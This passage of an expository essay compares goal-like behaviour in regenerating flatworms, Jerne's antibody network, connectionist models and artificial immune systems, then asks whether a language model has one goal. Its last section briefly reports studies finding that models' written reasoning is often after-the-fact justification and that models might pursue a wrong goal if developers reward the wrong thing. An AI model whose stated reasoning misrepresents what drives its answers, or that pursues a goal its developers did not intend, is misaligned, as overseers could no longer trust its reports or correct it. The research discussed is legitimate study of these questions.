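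Hill and Petersen (2018), in *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance*, altered the signals that pattern the body. This shifted the place where new eyes regenerate, while the old eyes survived where they were. Levin is therefore right that a worm's present anatomy can differ from what it would rebuild, but the explanation here is local. Migrating eye cells can join an existing eye even in the wrong place, and the old eye competes with a correctly placed one for these cells. If the old eye is gone, the patterning signals determine where a new one forms.

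The range of shapes that researchers can produce is also evidence, because a system with a few stable states should allow only a few shapes, whereas a detailed stored target might be editable piece by piece. The planarian results so far look more like the first possibility: worms regrow one head, two heads, no head, or the head of a related species. Deer antlers are better evidence for detailed editing, because the new branch appears where the old wound was.

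*The Role of Bioelectrical Patterns in Regulative Morphogenesis* (2024), a simulation study that also includes work on planarians, lists three ways an electrical pattern could guide growth: by encoding a shape directly, by encoding it indirectly, or by acting as a binary trigger. The trigger alone is enough to explain the two-headed worms. One bit at the rear end could determine whether the cells there make a head, and their ordinary genetic machinery could then build it.

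Double heads in another kind of flatworm also seem to reflect a choice between stable states. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* (2025) describes microscopic worms that sometimes grow a second head without drug treatment. The researchers cut five of these worms so that the middle piece kept only its backward-facing head. Three pieces kept that head and made it their new front end, while the other two began to reabsorb it. Assuming that the cells were all pursuing the normal body plan would lead to the wrong prediction for three of the five, but the sample is too small to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

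Recent work by supporters of the goal account has not yet distinguished it from the alternative. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose measuring biological intelligence by how much more efficiently a system searches than a random walk does. This makes the claim more precise, but a ball rolling downhill would also score well, since it reaches the bottom much sooner than a ball moving at random. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) predicts that disrupting the connections between cells should impair their ability to regulate the body, but so does the percolation model, which contains no goals.

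*Aging as a Loss of Goal‐Directedness* (2025) uses the word "goal" very broadly. It uses a simulation to suggest that a body that has reached its target shape may slowly drift away from it, which experiments could test. It also suggests that new life goals might protect older people from psychological decline. But a person's plans are so different from a tissue's stable shape that we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

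In *Looking for keys in model organisms* (October 2026), the philosopher Wiktor Rorot examines Levin's planarian research and argues that describing cell voltages as information is an incomplete "sketch", which guides research before anyone has fully justified it. Rorot credits the planarian work with testing its sketch by experiment, but warns that researchers who assign a function to one mechanism can overlook that mechanism's other functions and the other parts that contribute. For instance, gap junctions carry small molecules as well as electrical current, so blocking them changes more than voltage. Durant and colleagues partly answer this concern, because SCH-28080 reversed the effect by acting on an ion pump instead of on gap junctions.

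Levin's practical claim holds up better than the claim about a stored shape. His laboratory found the hidden change in normal-looking worms that other researchers had counted as treatment failures. However, a researcher who suspected several stable states would also have had a reason to cut the worms again, and models built from parts can lead to new experiments too. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (2019) presented a model that combined known gene interactions with the transport of signalling molecules along nerves. The model reproduced most published results on the head-to-tail axis and predicted new ones, which experiments then confirmed.

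A more decisive experiment would use a brief voltage pattern to try to specify an eye in an arbitrary new position. If the worm rebuilt the eye there after every cut, a switch between heads and tails would not be enough to explain the result.

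## Comparing the immune network with brains, colonies and learning machines

Researchers have compared the immune system with a brain, an ant colony, an ecosystem, a language and a computer program. Such similarities are easy to find because systems with many interacting parts usually have something in common. A comparison is useful when a result about one system also holds for the other. For example, a weight on a spring and the current in some electrical circuits follow the same equation, so an engineer who knows how the weight bounces can predict how the current will oscillate.

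Many comparisons with the immune system grew out of a theory by the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne that most immunologists have since abandoned.

### Jerne's network of antibodies

Antibodies are proteins, and the immune system can make antibodies against almost any protein. In 1974, Jerne proposed that this includes other antibodies. The part of an antibody that binds its target differs from one type of antibody to the next, so other antibodies can target its shape. Immunologists call this shape the antibody's idiotype and Jerne's proposal the idiotypic network.

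In his Nobel lecture, *The Generative Grammar of the Immune System* (1984), Jerne explained how an antigen could set off a chain of responses. The lymphocytes that fit the antigen multiply and release a large amount of one antibody. Other lymphocytes fit that antibody, so they multiply too and release a second antibody, which can provoke a third. Some of the second antibodies may resemble the original antigen, because they fit the same binding site on the first antibody. In one experiment the antigen was insulin, and some of the second antibodies acted like insulin.

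Jerne also based his argument on the number of antibody types. A person makes more than ten million of them, but only about 10,000 different proteins of other kinds, so most of the shapes that a lymphocyte could bind belong to other antibodies. Jerne concluded that the immune system is "mainly self-centered". In his view, antibodies respond mostly to one another, and an infection disturbs an existing balance. The number of types doesn't prove this, because a person has very little of each, only 5 to 10 micrograms on average by Jerne's own estimate. But he pointed out that even nanograms of an antibody against another antibody had strong effects in mice.

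If he was right, the network could explain why the immune system is active in rats raised without germs, and how immunity lasts. A typical lymphocyte lives for about five days, although some live for months, and immunity can last for 80 years, or about 5,800 of those five-day lifetimes. If only 99.9% of dying cells were replaced, 0.3% of the original number would be left after that time. Some feedback must keep the population steady, and antibodies that stimulate one another could provide it. But other kinds of feedback could too. For example, if cells compete for a limited supply of a growth signal, each cell gets more of it when there are fewer cells, so the cells multiply faster.

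Jerne compared the immune system with language. He likened the variable part of an antibody to a sentence, and took from the linguist Noam Chomsky the idea that a grammar can generate endlessly many sentences from a limited stock of parts. Antibodies also get their variety from combining parts. Each is built from seven gene segments, and if each segment came from a family of ten variants, there would be ten million combinations. Jerne found it harder to say what corresponds to meaning. The comparison gave immunologists a new way to describe the variety of antibodies, but no new result about them.

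### Why immunologists gave it up

Animals make antibodies against their own antibodies. *The past, present, and future of anti-idiotype antibodies* (Murphy, Collins and Kohler, 2025) describes experiments with phosphorylcholine, a small molecule to which many mice respond with antibodies that share an idiotype called T15. Mice given antibodies against T15 stopped responding to phosphorylcholine, and those treated as newborns stayed unresponsive for up to nine months. Kohler and a colleague later found that mice given only phosphorylcholine produced both the usual antibodies and antibodies against them.

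These experiments show that a large dose of the second antibody can shut down a response, but not that the amounts a mouse makes itself normally control its immune system. Measurements suggest that the chain fades quickly, since the second and later waves of antibody were 10 to 100 times weaker and eventually became undetectable.

The theory lost most of its appeal when treatments based on it failed. If a second antibody resembles the antigen, it should work as a vaccine without exposing the patient to the pathogen. Such vaccines worked in some animals but have generally had little success in people. Structural studies found that second antibodies did not copy the antigen in the way Jerne had supposed. Second antibodies that weren't thought to resemble the antigen could also provoke a response to it. Current textbooks often leave the network out.

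Murphy and colleagues, who are sympathetic to immune network theory, stress that nobody has disproved it. That is partly because the theory is so flexible. One antibody may stimulate or suppress another, and the chain may be long or short, so almost any result is compatible with some version of the network. Clonal selection, by contrast, specifically predicts that the cells that fit an antigen will multiply.

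Some parts of immune network theory have proved more useful than the whole theory. In a B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the cells that make antibodies, the tumour cells all carry the same receptor. In 1982, researchers treated a patient with antibodies against the idiotype of the tumour's receptor, and the patient responded. The treatment depends on one antibody binding to another but doesn't require a network.

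### An equation for the network

Jerne wanted a mathematical theory of the network, although he expected many immunologists to prefer what they would call real experimental facts. He warned that without one, immunology would remain "an ever accumulating catalogue" of phenomena. Perelson, a theoretical immunologist who quotes this warning, took up the task. He and the physicists Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard published a model simple enough to run on a computer (*The Immune System, Adaptation, and Machine Learning*, 1986).

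The model represents the shape of each antibody by a string of zeros and ones. Two antibodies bind if a long enough stretch of one string is the opposite of a stretch of the other. Aickelin and Dasgupta (2009), in *Artificial Immune Systems*, give a version of the model's main equation. With clearer symbols for the fit between molecules, the concentration xᵢ of antibody *i* changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = c [Σⱼ rᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − k₁ Σⱼ rⱼᵢxᵢxⱼ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ] − k₂xᵢ

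- Σⱼ rᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ is stimulation by other antibodies. The number rᵢⱼ is how well the binding site of antibody *i* fits antibody *j*.
- k₁ Σⱼ rⱼᵢxᵢxⱼ is suppression by antibodies whose binding sites fit antibody *i*. The constant k₁ sets how strong suppression is compared with stimulation.
- Σⱼ sᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ is stimulation by antigens. Here yⱼ is the concentration of antigen *j*, and sᵢⱼ is how well antibody *i* fits it.
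- k₂xᵢ is natural death or decay.

The constant *c* sets the overall speed of the interactions.

Suppose that antibody 1 fits an antigen, antibody 2 fits antibody 1, and the amount of antigen, *y*, stays constant. If every constant except k₂ is 1, the equations become

dx₁/dt = x₁(y − x₂ − k₂)

dx₂/dt = x₂(x₁ − k₂)

With y = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.1, the two antibodies balance when x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.4. Doubling the antigen raises x₂ to 0.9 but leaves x₁ at 0.1. Ecologists use the same equations for predators and prey. The antigen is like grass, antibody 1 like rabbits, and antibody 2 like foxes. In this simple model, more grass eventually feeds more foxes and leaves the average number of rabbits the same. The rabbit and fox populations rise and fall around the balance without settling there, so the antibodies must do so too.

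If an antibody 3 that fits antibody 2 is added, it suppresses antibody 2, which can then no longer control antibody 1, and there is no balance. Whether the response to an antigen stays under control would therefore depend on how many more antibodies happen to be in the chain. That is a poor way to protect a body, although a real response would also remove the antigen.

Jerne argued that at the molecular level there is no real difference between recognising and being recognised. If so, rᵢⱼ and rⱼᵢ are equal, and the first two terms combine into c(1 − k₁)Σⱼ rᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. The antibodies then stimulate one another if k₁ is less than 1, suppress one another if it is greater than 1, and have no effect on one another if it equals 1.

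### Can a network remember an infection?

The 1986 equation can't easily explain immune memory. With k₁ at 0.5, no antigen, and the other constants as before, two antibodies that fit each other equally well die out if both start below 0.2 and grow without limit if both start above it.

Later models avoided this by assuming that lymphocytes divide most when they receive a moderate amount of stimulation, *h*, and less when they receive very little or very much. One such response is

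f(h) = 100h / [(1 + h)(100 + h)]

If cells divide at the rate f(h) and die at a rate of 0.5, the population holds steady when f(h) = 0.5, at about h = 1 and h = 98. If we also assume a small supply of new cells from the bone marrow, two types that fit each other have three stable states. Both can be rare, or either can be at about 98 while the other is at about 1. An infection that pushed the pair out of the state where both are rare and into one of the others could leave a lasting trace, much as a brief drug treatment may switch a flatworm from one stable state to another.

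But if antibody 1 stays common by stimulating its neighbour, the neighbour may stimulate its own neighbours too. Suppose each active type activates two new ones. The tenth step would activate about a thousand types, and the 23rd more than eight million, most of the ten million that Jerne estimated. One infection would then disturb almost the entire immune system. If each type activates fewer than one other on average, the activity dies out instead.

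Mathematicians call this kind of spread percolation, and earlier work had claimed that it made network memory impossible. In response, Weisbuch, De Boer and Perelson (1990), in *Localized Memories in Idiotypic Networks*, looked for conditions in which the activity would stay local. Here a result from general network theory did carry over to immunology, but it made Jerne's theory harder to defend. The quickly fading waves of antibody in real animals suggest that percolation doesn't happen and that the links between antibodies are too weak to coordinate the whole system.

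### Antibodies and competing rules

Farmer and colleagues compared their model with the classifier system, a learning program designed by the computer scientist John Holland. It is a collection of simple rules, each with a condition and an action. The program keeps a short list of messages. When a message matches a rule's condition, the rule can post its action as a new message, which may trigger another rule. If too many rules match, they bid for a place on the list. Each rule has a strength, and stronger rules bid more.

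The program must then work out which rules deserve credit for a success, which is like the problem of crediting the right immune cells for a kill. Holland's solution, the "bucket brigade", makes each winning rule pass its bid to the rules that triggered it. Suppose that rule A triggers rule B, that B's action brings a reward of 20, and that each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. In the first round, A gives up 10 and receives 10 from B, so it stays at 100. B gives up 10 and receives the reward of 20, so it rises to 110. In the second round, B passes 11 to A, and A rises to 101. If this continues, both rules approach a strength of 200, even though only B receives the reward directly. The program also makes new rules by mutating and recombining old ones.

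Farmer and colleagues showed that simple versions of the classifier system can be written as equations of the same general kind as those for the immune network. In both, a population of strings changes as some strings match others, and the successful ones gain influence. But if a rule's condition corresponds to an antibody's binding site, the exchanges run in opposite directions. In the bucket brigade, a rule gives some of its strength to the rule whose message it matches, whereas an antibody multiplies at the expense of the antibody it binds. Results about the bucket brigade therefore don't automatically apply to antibodies.

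### Farmer's common scheme

Four years later, Farmer extended the comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for Connectionism* (1990). "Connectionism" usually refers to neural networks, computer models loosely based on the brain, but Farmer used it for any model whose parts interact only through an explicit list of connections, where those connections can change. In *Connecting Connectionist Models*, Forrest explains that a shared scheme was attractive because the research communities studying such systems had each developed their own terms and mathematics.

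These models can change at three speeds. The states of the parts change fastest, the strengths of the connections usually change more slowly as the system learns, and the pattern of connections changes most slowly. Farmer's table applies this scheme to four kinds of model. The last is an autocatalytic network, a set of chemicals that speed up one another's production. Such networks may have been important in the origin of life.

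| General term | Neural network | Classifier system | Immune network | Autocatalytic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Neuron | Message | Type of antibody | Type of polymer (chain molecule) |
| State | Activation | Intensity of the message | Concentration of antibody or antigen | Concentration of the polymer |
| Connection | Synapse | Rule | Chemical reaction between antibodies | Catalysed reaction |
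| Adjustable quantity | Weight of the connection | Strength and specificity of the rule | Strength of binding and number of lymphocytes | Speed of catalysis |
| Learning | Adjusting the weights | Bucket brigade | Clonal selection | Settling into a stable state |
| New connections | Growth and loss of synapses | Mutation and recombination of rules | Mutation and recombination of genes | Spontaneous reactions |

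The table helped with at least one practical question about classifier systems. A rule's conditions can contain wildcards, and in Holland's design a rule with more wildcards bids less. In network terms, such a rule is a set of connections that share one strength, and Farmer saw no obvious reason for these connections to be weaker. Numerical experiments with simplified classifier systems seemed to support his view.

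The table also showed a possible weakness of immune networks. In a neural network, each connection has its own adjustable weight, but an antibody's fit with another antibody is fixed. The immune network in Farmer's model learns only by changing the number of lymphocytes of each type, which alters all of that type's connections at once. A network of 100 neurons can have 9,900 separately adjustable weights, while a network of 100 antibody types has only 100 lymphocyte numbers to adjust. Farmer suspected that this would limit what the immune network could learn. The table also led him to guess that T cells, which the model left out, might adjust particular connections, because a T cell can respond both to a B cell and to the antigen that the B cell presents.

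Farmer warned that the scheme gives only a "glimpse" of what the systems share. It reduces a neuron's state to one number and requires the modeller to list every connection. It has no built-in representation of space, which is a serious omission for ant colonies and immune systems, whose parts mostly affect those nearby. Farmer also called the equations in the 1986 immune model highly idealised.

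A more recent comparison, *Natural Machine Learning (NML) Shapes the Adaptive Immune System* (2025), borrows terms from machine learning and describes immune responses as the product of training, prompts and feedback. It counts both the transfer of antibodies from mother to fetus and contact with helpful microbes as training. These processes have so little in common with each other, or with the training of a neural network, that it is hard to see which results could carry over.

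### Mitchell's four principles

Mitchell avoids the need for matching equations by looking for general principles that immune systems and ant colonies share. She identifies four:

- **Information about the whole system is in the statistics of its parts.** The mix of lymphocytes reflects the pathogens in the body, and the number of ants on each trail reflects where the food is. No part reads these totals. Each cell or ant takes a small sample and acts when some threshold is reached.
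- **Randomness is essential.** Random receptors and random searching let a limited number of parts explore a much larger number of possibilities.
- **Many small searches run in parallel.** The system puts more resources into those that are going well, without abandoning the rest.
- **Open-ended and focused exploration continue together.** Lymphocytes with new receptors keep patrolling while others refine their fit to a known pathogen. The balance usually moves from open-ended to focused as information comes in.

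The principles also fit honeybee swarms, which Mitchell didn't discuss. Scouts search independently, good sites attract more scouts, and a quorum acts as the threshold. The principles fit flatworms less well, because a tail piece doesn't try out many body shapes and then put more cells into the promising ones. So they seem to describe distributed systems that search, not all distributed systems.

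The principles also don't specify how much exploration is enough. A colony of Argentine ants can stay on a long path after a shorter one opens, although the principles alone would lead us to expect it to keep exploring and find the shorter one.

Mitchell's main example of using the principles is Copycat, a program she developed with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. It solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what is the analogous change to iijjkk?" Its many small processes look for patterns at random, and promising patterns get more attention. As the program makes progress, its search becomes less random. Mitchell had already compared Copycat with the immune system in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001).

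Copycat shows that a program with this design can work, but not that each principle is necessary. To test that, researchers would have to remove one principle at a time and see how performance changes. Copycat's self-monitoring is also more centralised than that of an ant colony or the immune system. The program calculates a single "temperature" from how well its patterns fit together overall, and this number controls how random its decisions are. Neither biological system is known to have a part that does this.

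### Solid and liquid brains

In *Liquid brains, solid brains* (2019), Ricard Solé, Melanie Moses and Stephanie Forrest distinguish systems by whether their parts stay in place. The neurons in a "solid" brain have lasting connections. Ants and immune cells form "liquid" brains, because they move around and interact with others they meet.

This distinction helps explain why applying results from neural networks to colonies is risky. A solid brain can store what it has learned in the strengths of particular connections. A liquid brain can't rely on the same two parts meeting again, so it has to store the past in other ways, such as the number of parts of each type, the state of each part, or marks left in the environment. For example, an immune system keeps many lymphocytes that match a past infection, and an ant colony keeps a scent trail.

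It also suggests changing the space as a way to intervene, since in a liquid system this can change the behaviour of the whole even if every part stays the same. For example, a collapsed entrance seemed to split a harvester ant colony's foraging in two, and crowding affected the behaviour of simulated helper T cells. Farmer's table has no row for either effect.

Still, some results carry over from solid to liquid brains. The comparison between honeybee swarms and neural decision models was only partly right, but it was specific enough for researchers to test against real swarms, unlike the general statement that a swarm is like a brain.

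Other systems fall between the two categories. Many of a flatworm's cells stay beside the same neighbours and exchange electrical signals with them, while young cells migrate to the organs they will join. A 2026 paper on "cognition spaces" by Solé and other researchers compares cells, brains, artificial agents, and groups of humans and machines along graded dimensions instead of sorting them into two classes. The resulting map has large gaps where no known system lies. A gap might mark a combination of properties that physics rules out or one that nobody has built yet, so the map is mainly useful for identifying questions to study.

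### Building an artificial immune system

If the immune system contains a good general method for detecting threats, engineers should be able to copy it. According to Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System*, Forrest, Perelson and their colleagues made the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. In *Self–Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), they wanted to detect files that had been modified, for example by a virus.

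Their method imitates negative selection rather than Jerne's network. In negative selection, the body destroys developing T cells that bind to its own molecules. The program treats the data to be protected as a set of strings, called "self". It generates random strings as possible detectors and throws away any that match self. It then periodically compares the surviving detectors with the data. If one matches, the data must have changed.

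Suppose a protected string is 00000, and two strings match if they agree in at least three neighbouring positions. The candidate 00011 agrees with it in the first three positions, so the program discards it. The candidate 01010 never agrees with it in more than one position in a row, so it becomes a detector. If someone changes the protected string to 01011, the detector matches it in the first four positions and raises an alarm. This detector would miss a change to 11111, so the program needs other detectors.

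The method can detect a change that nobody has seen before, unlike a program that looks for known viruses. Different computers can also hold different detectors, so no single machine has to do all the checking. But the number of candidate detectors the program has to generate can rise steeply with the number of strings it protects. For a rough calculation, suppose that a random detector has a 1% chance of matching any given string. The program then needs about 460 detectors to have a 99% chance of catching one altered string. With 100 protected strings, about 37% of candidates match none of them and can be kept, so the program has to generate about 1,250. With 1,000 protected strings, only about one candidate in 23,000 can be kept, and the program has to generate more than ten million.

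A stricter matching rule reduces the number of candidates needed. If the chance of a match is 0.1%, about 12,500 are enough for the 1,000 strings. But the program then needs about 4,600 detectors, and it would be simpler to keep a copy of the 1,000 strings and look for differences. The method makes more sense in a body, where each lymphocyte carries only one type of receptor and no cell could store or search a complete list.

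Later researchers used negative selection to detect attacks on computer networks, and Aickelin and Dasgupta describe problems with this use. Tests on real network traffic confirmed that the method scaled badly. Normal traffic also changes over time, most unfamiliar traffic is harmless, and some attacks come from trusted insiders. Such systems can produce thousands of false alarms, and in one design a human operator had to decide which alarms were real before the program could store them in memory.

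These problems resemble those that led Matzinger to argue that the immune system responds to danger rather than to whatever is foreign. Aickelin and Dasgupta suggested a similar change for computers. A program could look for combinations of warning signs, such as crashes or attempts to open forbidden files, and examine only the activity around them. They acknowledged that someone would still have to define a good danger signal. Evolution has shaped the signals immune cells respond to, but a programmer has to decide what counts as harm to a computer.

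### What engineers did get from it

Jerne's network has been more useful for recommending films than for explaining immunity. In a program that Aickelin and Dasgupta describe, the "antigen" is a person who wants a recommendation and the "antibodies" are other users. Users gain influence if their tastes are similar to the person's, but users who resemble one another suppress each other. Suppose users A and B each match the person with a score of 0.8 and have a similarity of 1 to each other, while user C matches the person with a score of 0.7 and has a similarity of 0.1 to both A and B. If each unit of similarity to another user reduces growth by 0.2, the influence of A and B each grows at 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.58, and C's grows at 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.66. C gains influence faster despite being a slightly worse match, which makes the recommendations more varied. The equation can produce this effect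 whether or not antibodies regulate one another in the body.

It can be hard to tell how much the immune part of such a program contributes. A 2010 review, also titled *Artificial Immune Systems*, describes a network that learns the matches between antibodies and antigens through reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. If the program does well, the reinforcement learning may be mostly responsible.

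*Using Genetic Algorithms to Explore Pattern Recognition in the Immune System* (1993), by Forrest, Javornik and colleagues, reports a clearer success. A genetic algorithm improves a population of possible solutions by copying the best ones with mutations. It often ends up with many copies of one solution, even when the problem needs several different ones. Programmers had dealt with this by "fitness sharing", in which similar solutions divide their reward. Forrest and colleagues found that their immune model did something equivalent without an explicit rule for it.

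Suppose that 90 antibodies specialise in pathogen A and 10 in pathogen B, that both pathogens are equally common, and that each encounter rewards only one matching antibody. An antibody against B will then receive, on average, nine times as many rewards as an antibody against A. The antibodies against B multiply until the two groups are equal, even though nothing measures how varied the population is. The immune model is a genetic algorithm, so this is also a result about genetic algorithms.

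### The four natural cases side by side

The table below compares the natural systems. Its fourth column gives the outcome that an observer might call each system's goal. In the immune system, colonies and swarms, no known part represents that outcome for the whole system. Researchers still dispute whether flatworms store a target shape.

| System | Parts | Main signals | What plays the role of the goal | What shifts it | How it fails |
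|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune system | Lymphocytes and other immune cells | Antigens, cytokines, signs of damage | Clearing pathogens with little harm to the body | How dangerous the pathogen is, how fragile the tissue is, how crowded the cells are | Allergy, autoimmune disease, cytokine storms |
| Ant colony | Workers | Rates of contact, smells, scent trails | Getting food without losing too much water | Humidity, the return of foragers, the workers' tolerance of water stress | Staying on a long path, or losing coordination when the nest entrance collapses |
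| Honeybee swarm or rock ant colony choosing a nest | Scouts | Dances and stop signals in bees, leading nestmates in rock ants, quorums in both | Moving together into one good nest | The quality of the available sites, the strength of stop signals, the size of the quorum | Deadlock, early mistakes that spread, a split group |
| Regenerating flatworm | Stem cells, muscle cells and their neighbours | Wnt proteins, the *notum* gene's protein, voltage | Rebuilding a body of normal shape | Brief changes in electrical signalling, altered position signals | Two heads or none, organs left in the wrong place |

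## Whether a single language model has one goal or many

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It contains a huge number of components that influence one another, and they don't obviously form a system with one goal, even though people talk to the model as if it were one person.

The model represents each token by a list of thousands of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers. Each layer contains many components, including attention heads, which bring in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and neurons, which respond to patterns in a token's own list. Each component reads the list and adds its result to it, and later components read the sum. Researchers call this shared state the residual stream. If the text so far is "The capital of France is", one component might add a pattern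 that stands for France, and another might add one for capital cities. A later component that responds to the two together could then make "Paris" the most likely next token. The model adds a token to the text and repeats the process.

Training adjusts billions of connections so that the whole model predicts text better or earns more reward. Each component ends up doing whatever helped with that, and nobody assigns one to hold the model's goal. As in stigmergy, the components affect one another through what they add to a shared list. But a component can draw on the whole list, while an ant smells only the trail near it. Training could therefore turn one component into something close to a central controller, although the design doesn't require it.

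In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a mind made of mindless parts. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one process finds a block, another grasps it, and another puts it in place. Even the process in charge of building does little more than switch the others on and off. Unlike Minsky's processes, many components of a language model have no job that anyone can name.

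### The same model with different aims

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, written by and about people with all kinds of aims. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what both characters want, but it doesn't have to pursue either aim.

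In the second stage, developers train the model to respond as one character, a helpful AI called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that we can predict much of what the model does by asking what this character would do. They don't claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how much of the model's behaviour it explains.

People can prompt a model to play a different character, and even the story around a task can change what the model does. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) turned one investigation into three games, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. In each game, the model could read documents, talk to people, run tests or move around. The researchers also gave it one of ten personalities, such as "methodical and thorough".

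Across 1,890 sessions with Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. The models talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story. Reading more was associated with success in the computer story. But talking more in the disease story and running more tests in the crime story were each associated with failure in two of the three models, so these habits weren't simply good adaptations to the task.

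A personality carried over from one story to another mainly when its description pointed to a particular action, such as learning through conversation. When the researchers removed the words that pointed to an action from one description, that personality's consistency across stories fell by 95%.

These results show a change in method more than in aim, since the task was always to find the cause and deal with it. Roles can affect aims more directly. In the climate-policy game of *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), models played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and their role descriptions influenced their choices more than the payoffs did.

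But an assigned role doesn't always determine how a model answers. *RoleCDE* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which the role conflicted with values they had acquired in training, and the models often followed the trained values. The effect of a role also depends on the model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 personal attributes, such as tolerance of risk, shifted the answers of seven small models before and after training. They described the effect of training with a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of task. When they used one model's multipliers to predict another's answers, adjusting only their overall size, the predictions were worse than those from a single shared multiplier in 40 of 42 cases.

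### Several perspectives in one piece of reasoning

Many recent language models are trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that this reasoning works like a conversation between people with different views. They gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models not trained to do this. They then used another language model to count features of conversation in the reasoning.

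After adjusting for length, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same base model. It was also 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. The same differences between QwQ-32B and its own counterpart were 46 and 38 points, and QwQ-32B's reasoning was 29 points more likely to contain conflicts between perspectives. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire," the judging model identified seven perspectives in its reasoning, including one that suggested new wordings and one that objected when those wordings added ideas.

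Kim and colleagues then tested whether conversation helps. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many simpler patterns called features. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, one feature was active on words like "Oh!" that mark surprise in a conversation. The researchers strengthened it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours they measured became more common. Weakening the feature lowered accuracy only slightly, to 23.8%.

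They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting but none for conversation. It still began to question itself and set perspectives against each other. Training it first on examples of dialogue made it learn faster. After 40 steps, it solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for a copy first trained on monologues. A copy trained on neither eventually caught up.

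The steering result is good evidence that this style of reasoning can help, but the experiments don't show that the model contains several agents. The judging model was fairly good at separating the speakers in transcripts of human debates, with 82% accuracy for two speakers and 69% for four. But a debate has a correct number of speakers, while objections and replies can also appear in a single author's notes. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results more often, and the researchers attribute about a fifth of the improvement to checking and similar habits, based on their statistical analysis.

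Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what determines an answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut models' reasoning short at different points and sampled the answers that followed. It concluded that when current models decide whether to comply with a request, their reasoning is mostly justification after the fact. *Lie to Me* (2026) checked whether models acknowledge hints they have received, and rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning faithful 74.8% of the time.

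Even if the perspectives are real, they needn't have different goals. Engineers who argue about how to build a bridge all want it to stand. In these experiments, the perspectives compete over how to solve the same problem.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a model were pursuing a wrong goal, it should keep making the same kind of mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' mistakes are by giving them the same tasks many times. They divided the error into two parts:

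error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a bias² of 9 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its error-incoherence is 100%. A model that alternates between 1 and 5 has a bias² of 9 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or 31%. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this calculation based on probabilities.

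The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from inconsistency. Question difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were also less consistent, although they were about as accurate.

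Larger models made fewer mistakes. Their mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. A model can improve overall and still become more incoherent by this measure, which is the share of error due to variance. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 while variance falls only from 4 to 2, total error drops from 13 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 31% to 67%.

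The researchers found the same pattern when they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to stay on the path towards it.

Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias, just as a larger ant colony behaves more steadily because it averages over more ants. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging 16 independent answers cuts the variance to 0.25 and error-incoherence to 20%. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one before making the next.

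Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is reasonable for tasks like the ones they tested, but error-incoherence doesn't directly measure whether a model has a goal. A model could make scattered errors while pursuing one goal, just as a bad darts player scatters darts while aiming at one spot. Consistent mistakes can also come from a false belief instead of a wrong goal. The researchers saw no serious flaw in the training objectives for their tasks, but they warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve.

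The models in that study date from 2025 and are no longer the strongest. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found related behaviour across 11 families of leading models. On tasks that a model completed only some of the time, the failed runs gradually drifted away from the sequence of tools that successful runs tend to use. A single early mistake usually wasn't the cause. On tasks that a model always failed, it more consistently took the same wrong path.

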